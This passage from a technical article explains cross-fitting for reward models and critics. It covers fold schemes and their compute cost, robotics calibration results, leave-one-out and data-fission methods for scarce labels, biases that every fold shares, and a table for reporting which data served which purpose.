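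Tan and colleagues used one level of splitting for their simpler rules, which rely only on variances and covariances from the training folds. Those rules also worked better. When two or three aspects were chosen per paper, the simple rule's average prediction error was 0.010 to 0.028 points lower on the reviewers' ten-point scale. The experiments compare rules for choosing aspects, so they don't show how much the second split contributed. But they suggest trying a simple correction first, since a flexible one needs more splitting and may still do worse.

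### Cross-fitted critics and value targets

The clearest tests of cross-fitting a learned scorer come from robotics, so they apply to reward models only by analogy.

In the system that Zhao and colleagues built, a critic predicts how well an attempt will turn out from a given moment. Each short stretch of movement gets the score

$$A_t=\sum_{j=0}^{N-1} r_{t+j}+V(s_{t+N})-V(s_t)$$

where $r$ is the reward at each step, $V$ is the critic's prediction, and $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$. The score is positive if the stretch went better than the critic expected. The system labels the top 30% of stretches for each task as good, and the policy learns to produce movements like them.

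If the critic has memorised the total reward that followed each moment in its training recordings, $A_t$ is zero for every stretch, because the total from step $t$ equals the reward during the stretch plus the total from step $t+N$. A correction term vanishes in the same way when a judge has memorised its labels. The failure is harder to notice here because the system still labels the top 30% of stretches as good, even though only small fitting errors determine which ones those are. Zhao and colleagues present this as a possible failure and don't claim that it occurred in their runs.

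A critic that scored its own training recordings was compared with cross-fitted critics. The success rates below come from two simulated robot benchmarks and are averaged over five training runs. Calibration error is the typical gap between predicted and actual outcomes, which range from −1 to 0.

| Critic | Training updates per critic | LIBERO-Plus success | RoboTwin success | Calibration error |
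|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-sample | 8,000 | 84.8% | 43.4% | 0.039 |
| Two folds | 8,000 | 87.0% | 45.2% | 0.025 |
| Five folds | 8,000 | 84.7% | 43.3% | 0.024 |
| Two folds, same total training | 4,000 | 84.1% | 42.7% | not reported |

Cross-fitting clearly improved calibration, but its effect on the policy is much less certain. The two-fold version raised success by about 2 points over the in-sample one, but this gain disappeared when the two critics shared the same total amount of training. Using five folds calibrated the critic equally well but did not raise success. Zhao and colleagues therefore justify cross-fitting by the critic's accuracy on held-out recordings and do not claim that it always produces a better policy.

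Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating World Action Models*, found a larger benefit. They trained a small predictor to estimate the probability that a robot will complete its task. Final outcomes are a noisy guide to the early steps of an attempt, so the training target also uses the predictor's estimates at later steps:

$$G_k=(1-\lambda)\sum_{n=1}^{T-k-1}\lambda^{n-1}q_{k+n}+\lambda^{T-k-1}Y$$

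Here $q_{k+n}$ is the estimate $n$ steps later, $Y$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and $T$ is the number of steps. With $\lambda=0.8$ and five steps remaining, the outcome has a weight of 0.33 and the later estimates have a combined weight of 0.67. If the predictor has already trained on the same attempt, those estimates reflect how that attempt ended, and the predictor is then trained to match its own overconfident estimates.

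Li and colleagues therefore divided the scenes into two halves, trained a predictor on each, and used it to compute targets for the other half. They tested three kinds of target on attempts that none of the predictors had seen:

| Training target | Calibration error | Failures missed | Better action identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final outcome only | 6.8% | 36.2% | 72.4% |
| Later estimates, no cross-fitting | 8.7% | 22.8% | 81.9% |
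| Later estimates, cross-fitted | 3.1% | 13.8% | 86.7% |

The last column resembles a reward model's accuracy. It covers 1,000 pairs of actions from identical situations, where one action led to success and the other to failure. Compared with training on outcomes alone, using the later estimates without cross-fitting improved the ranking of actions but made the probabilities less reliable. Cross-fitting improved both. The results come from one robot model and have no error bars, but the differences are too large to be sampling noise in the test.

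### The cost of training several reward models

The table shows the number of training runs for the 45,000 comparisons, including the one for the final model. Compute is measured in full runs, assuming it is proportional to the number of comparisons.

| Scheme | Runs | Smallest training set | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two folds | 3 | 22,500 | 2 |
| Five folds | 6 | 36,000 | 5 |
| Five folds, one kept for the correction | 6 | 27,000 | 4 |
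| Five folds with a full second split | 16 | 27,000 | 11 |

The third scheme rotates the folds, as suggested earlier for AI judges, fitting the correction on one fold and applying it to another. It needs far fewer resources than the full second split, but fits each correction on only 9,000 comparisons.

A team can save most of this compute by freezing the language model and training only a small part for each fold. Zhao and colleagues did this, and their two critics together took 8.4 GPU-hours per round of training, compared with 31.2 for the policy. If only the last layer changes, the team can compute each answer's features once and then fit five last layers with almost no additional compute.

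The frozen part of the model must not have been trained on the same comparisons. Zhao and colleagues allow every fold to use the same pretrained encoder, but not one fine-tuned on the complete dataset. A team that fine-tunes a reward model on all 45,000 comparisons and then refits its last layer five times has not cross-fitted it, because the features already depend on every label.

Refitting only the last layer may also be too weak. Li and colleagues froze a robot model with about 6 billion parameters and added a predictor with 13 million, most of them in adapters (small trainable additions to existing layers). Without the adapters, the predictor identified the better action 58% of the time instead of 87%, and calibration error rose from 3.1% to 14.2%. Adapters may be a better compromise for reward models too, although the frozen model had been trained to control robots, not to predict success.

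Fold models trained with little compute are suitable for finding suspect labels, but they are a poor basis for calibrating a fully fine-tuned final model, which will make different errors and may be much more confident.

Even when the training method is identical, the final model differs from the models that produced the out-of-fold scores because it has trained on 25% more data than each of the five fold models. Suppose these reward models could reach 80% accuracy with unlimited data, and their shortfall from 80% is inversely proportional to the square root of the training set's size. If the fold models average 74%, the final model should reach about 74.6%. With two folds, the average would be about 72.4%, and the gap would grow to more than 2 points.

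Averaging the five fold models instead of training a final one doesn't quite solve this. Scoring would take five times as much compute, and the calibration would still be based on scores from single models, because each comparison was left out of only one fold model's training data. The average's scores will usually have a narrower spread than a single model's.

The final test on the 5,000 is therefore essential. If the team expects the final model's confidence to differ, it can recalibrate the model on 1,000 of them and test it on the other 4,000, which raises the standard error of the accuracy only from 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points. The team has to choose this split before looking at the results.

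### When labels are scarce

With only a few hundred or a few thousand comparisons, holding out a fifth of them can noticeably weaken each model. Leaving out one comparison at a time avoids this but would require thousands of training runs. For a last layer fitted by least squares to fixed features, a formula gives the exact result from a single fit:

$$y_i-\hat y_i^{(-i)}=\frac{y_i-\hat y_i}{1-h_i}$$

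The left side is the leave-one-out error, which is the error for item $i$ when the model trains without it, and $h_i$ measures how strongly the item's own label affects its prediction. The average of $h_i$ is the number of features divided by the number of items. With 4,096 features and 45,000 items, the average is 0.09, so leave-one-out errors are typically about 10% larger than in-sample errors. With 5,000 items, the average is 0.82, and leave-one-out errors are more than five times as large as in-sample errors.

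Reward models use a logarithmic loss, for which the leave-one-out formula is only approximate. The formula also covers only the last layer, so it cannot undo memorisation in the features. If a prompt has 36 related comparisons, the team needs a version that leaves out all 36 together.

Statisticians can also split single data points by adding random noise, as *Data fission* (2021) describes. If a rating $Y$ has normally distributed noise of known variance, and $Z$ is new noise drawn with the same variance, then $Y+Z$ and $Y-Z$ are independent, because their covariance is the variance of $Y$ minus that of $Z$, which is zero. An analyst can fit a model to one and test it on the other, though each has twice the noise variance of the original.

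Data thinning, which splits a value into two independent parts that together determine it, doesn't work for the label on a single comparison. *Generalized Data Thinning Using Sufficient Statistics* (2023) proves that no method can thin a yes-or-no label. The label would have to be a sum of one quantity from each part. But a sum of two independent quantities that both vary takes at least three values, and the label has only two.

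Fission is possible because it doesn't require independence. *Discussion of "Data fission"* (2024) gives the version for yes-or-no labels. The analyst makes a copy $Y'$ of each label, flips it with probability $\epsilon$, and fits the model to the copies. The original label then follows

$$P(Y=1\mid Y')=\frac{\theta}{\theta+(1-\theta)\left(\frac{\epsilon}{1-\epsilon}\right)^{2Y'-1}}$$

where $\theta$ is the probability that the original label is 1. If $\theta$ is 0.7 and the flip rate is 20%, the original is 1 with probability 0.90 when the copy is 1 and 0.37 when the copy is 0.

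A team can't just measure accuracy on the original labels, because a reward model that has memorised the copies will agree with about 80% of the originals, however poor it is on new answers. The test has to use the formula, which for a 20% flip rate means adding 1.39 to the score difference when the copy is 1 and subtracting 1.39 when it is 0. According to the 2024 discussion, the method first proposed for logistic regression also does not allow inference about the coefficients the analyst cares about. *Inference conditional on selection* (2026), a review, cites newer applications of fission to logistic regression and networks.

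Fission offers little advantage for most preference data. With $\theta=0.7$ and a 20% flip rate, the copy contains about a third of the label's information about the score difference, leaving two thirds for the test. A team can get the same division by training on a third of its comparisons and testing on the rest. Fission is more attractive if every comparison is unusual and has to appear in both parts. If several people labelled each comparison, the team can instead put some people's labels in one part and the rest in the other.

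Collecting new labels is often the simplest option. With 1,000 new comparisons, a team can measure the final model's average overconfidence with a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, which is precise enough to correct a large bias. The team doesn't need fold models, and it calibrates the model it will use. The new comparisons can also include the policy's latest answers, which the original data cannot contain. But if the team uses all 1,000 comparisons for the correction, it needs additional ones for testing.

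### Errors that every fold shares

Splitting the data cannot remove a bias that all the annotators share, and the final test will not reveal it because the test labels have the same bias. If nearly all the annotators wrongly choose the longer answer in 10% of comparisons, up to 10 percentage points of a reward model's measured accuracy may come from agreeing with these mistakes. To detect the bias, the team needs outside evidence, such as expert judgments or questions with verifiable answers.

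Splitting the data can't supply information the dataset lacks, either. In Tan and colleagues' data, at most 4% of reviews discussed ethics. When the rule for choosing aspects could select only a few, it never selected ethics, because the human judgments on it hardly varied. Every fold had the same shortage of information about ethics. Tan and colleagues recommend deciding in advance to have people judge such aspects, whatever the rule selects.

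The 5,000 comparisons also can't replace a test of the policy's own answers. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* scored its final policies with another reward model whose training data overlapped only slightly with the first one's.

### A record of which data did which job

The phrase "we used a held-out set" doesn't tell a reader whether the team also used that set for calibration or for choosing between models. A short table can, as in this one for the worked example:

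| Item to report | Worked example |
|---|---|
| What stayed together in the split | all comparisons with the same or a near-duplicate prompt |
| Data for the fold models | 36,000 comparisons each |
| Data for choosing training settings | 3,600 within each 36,000 |
| Data for the corrections | out-of-fold scores and original labels for 45,000 |
| Data for the final model | 45,000 comparisons |
| Data for the published figures | 5,000 comparisons, used once |
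| Model the figures describe | the final model with its corrections |
| Overlap between training and test | annotators and source models, but no prompts |

If the team tested on the 5,000 more than once, it should also report how many times and what it changed after each test.
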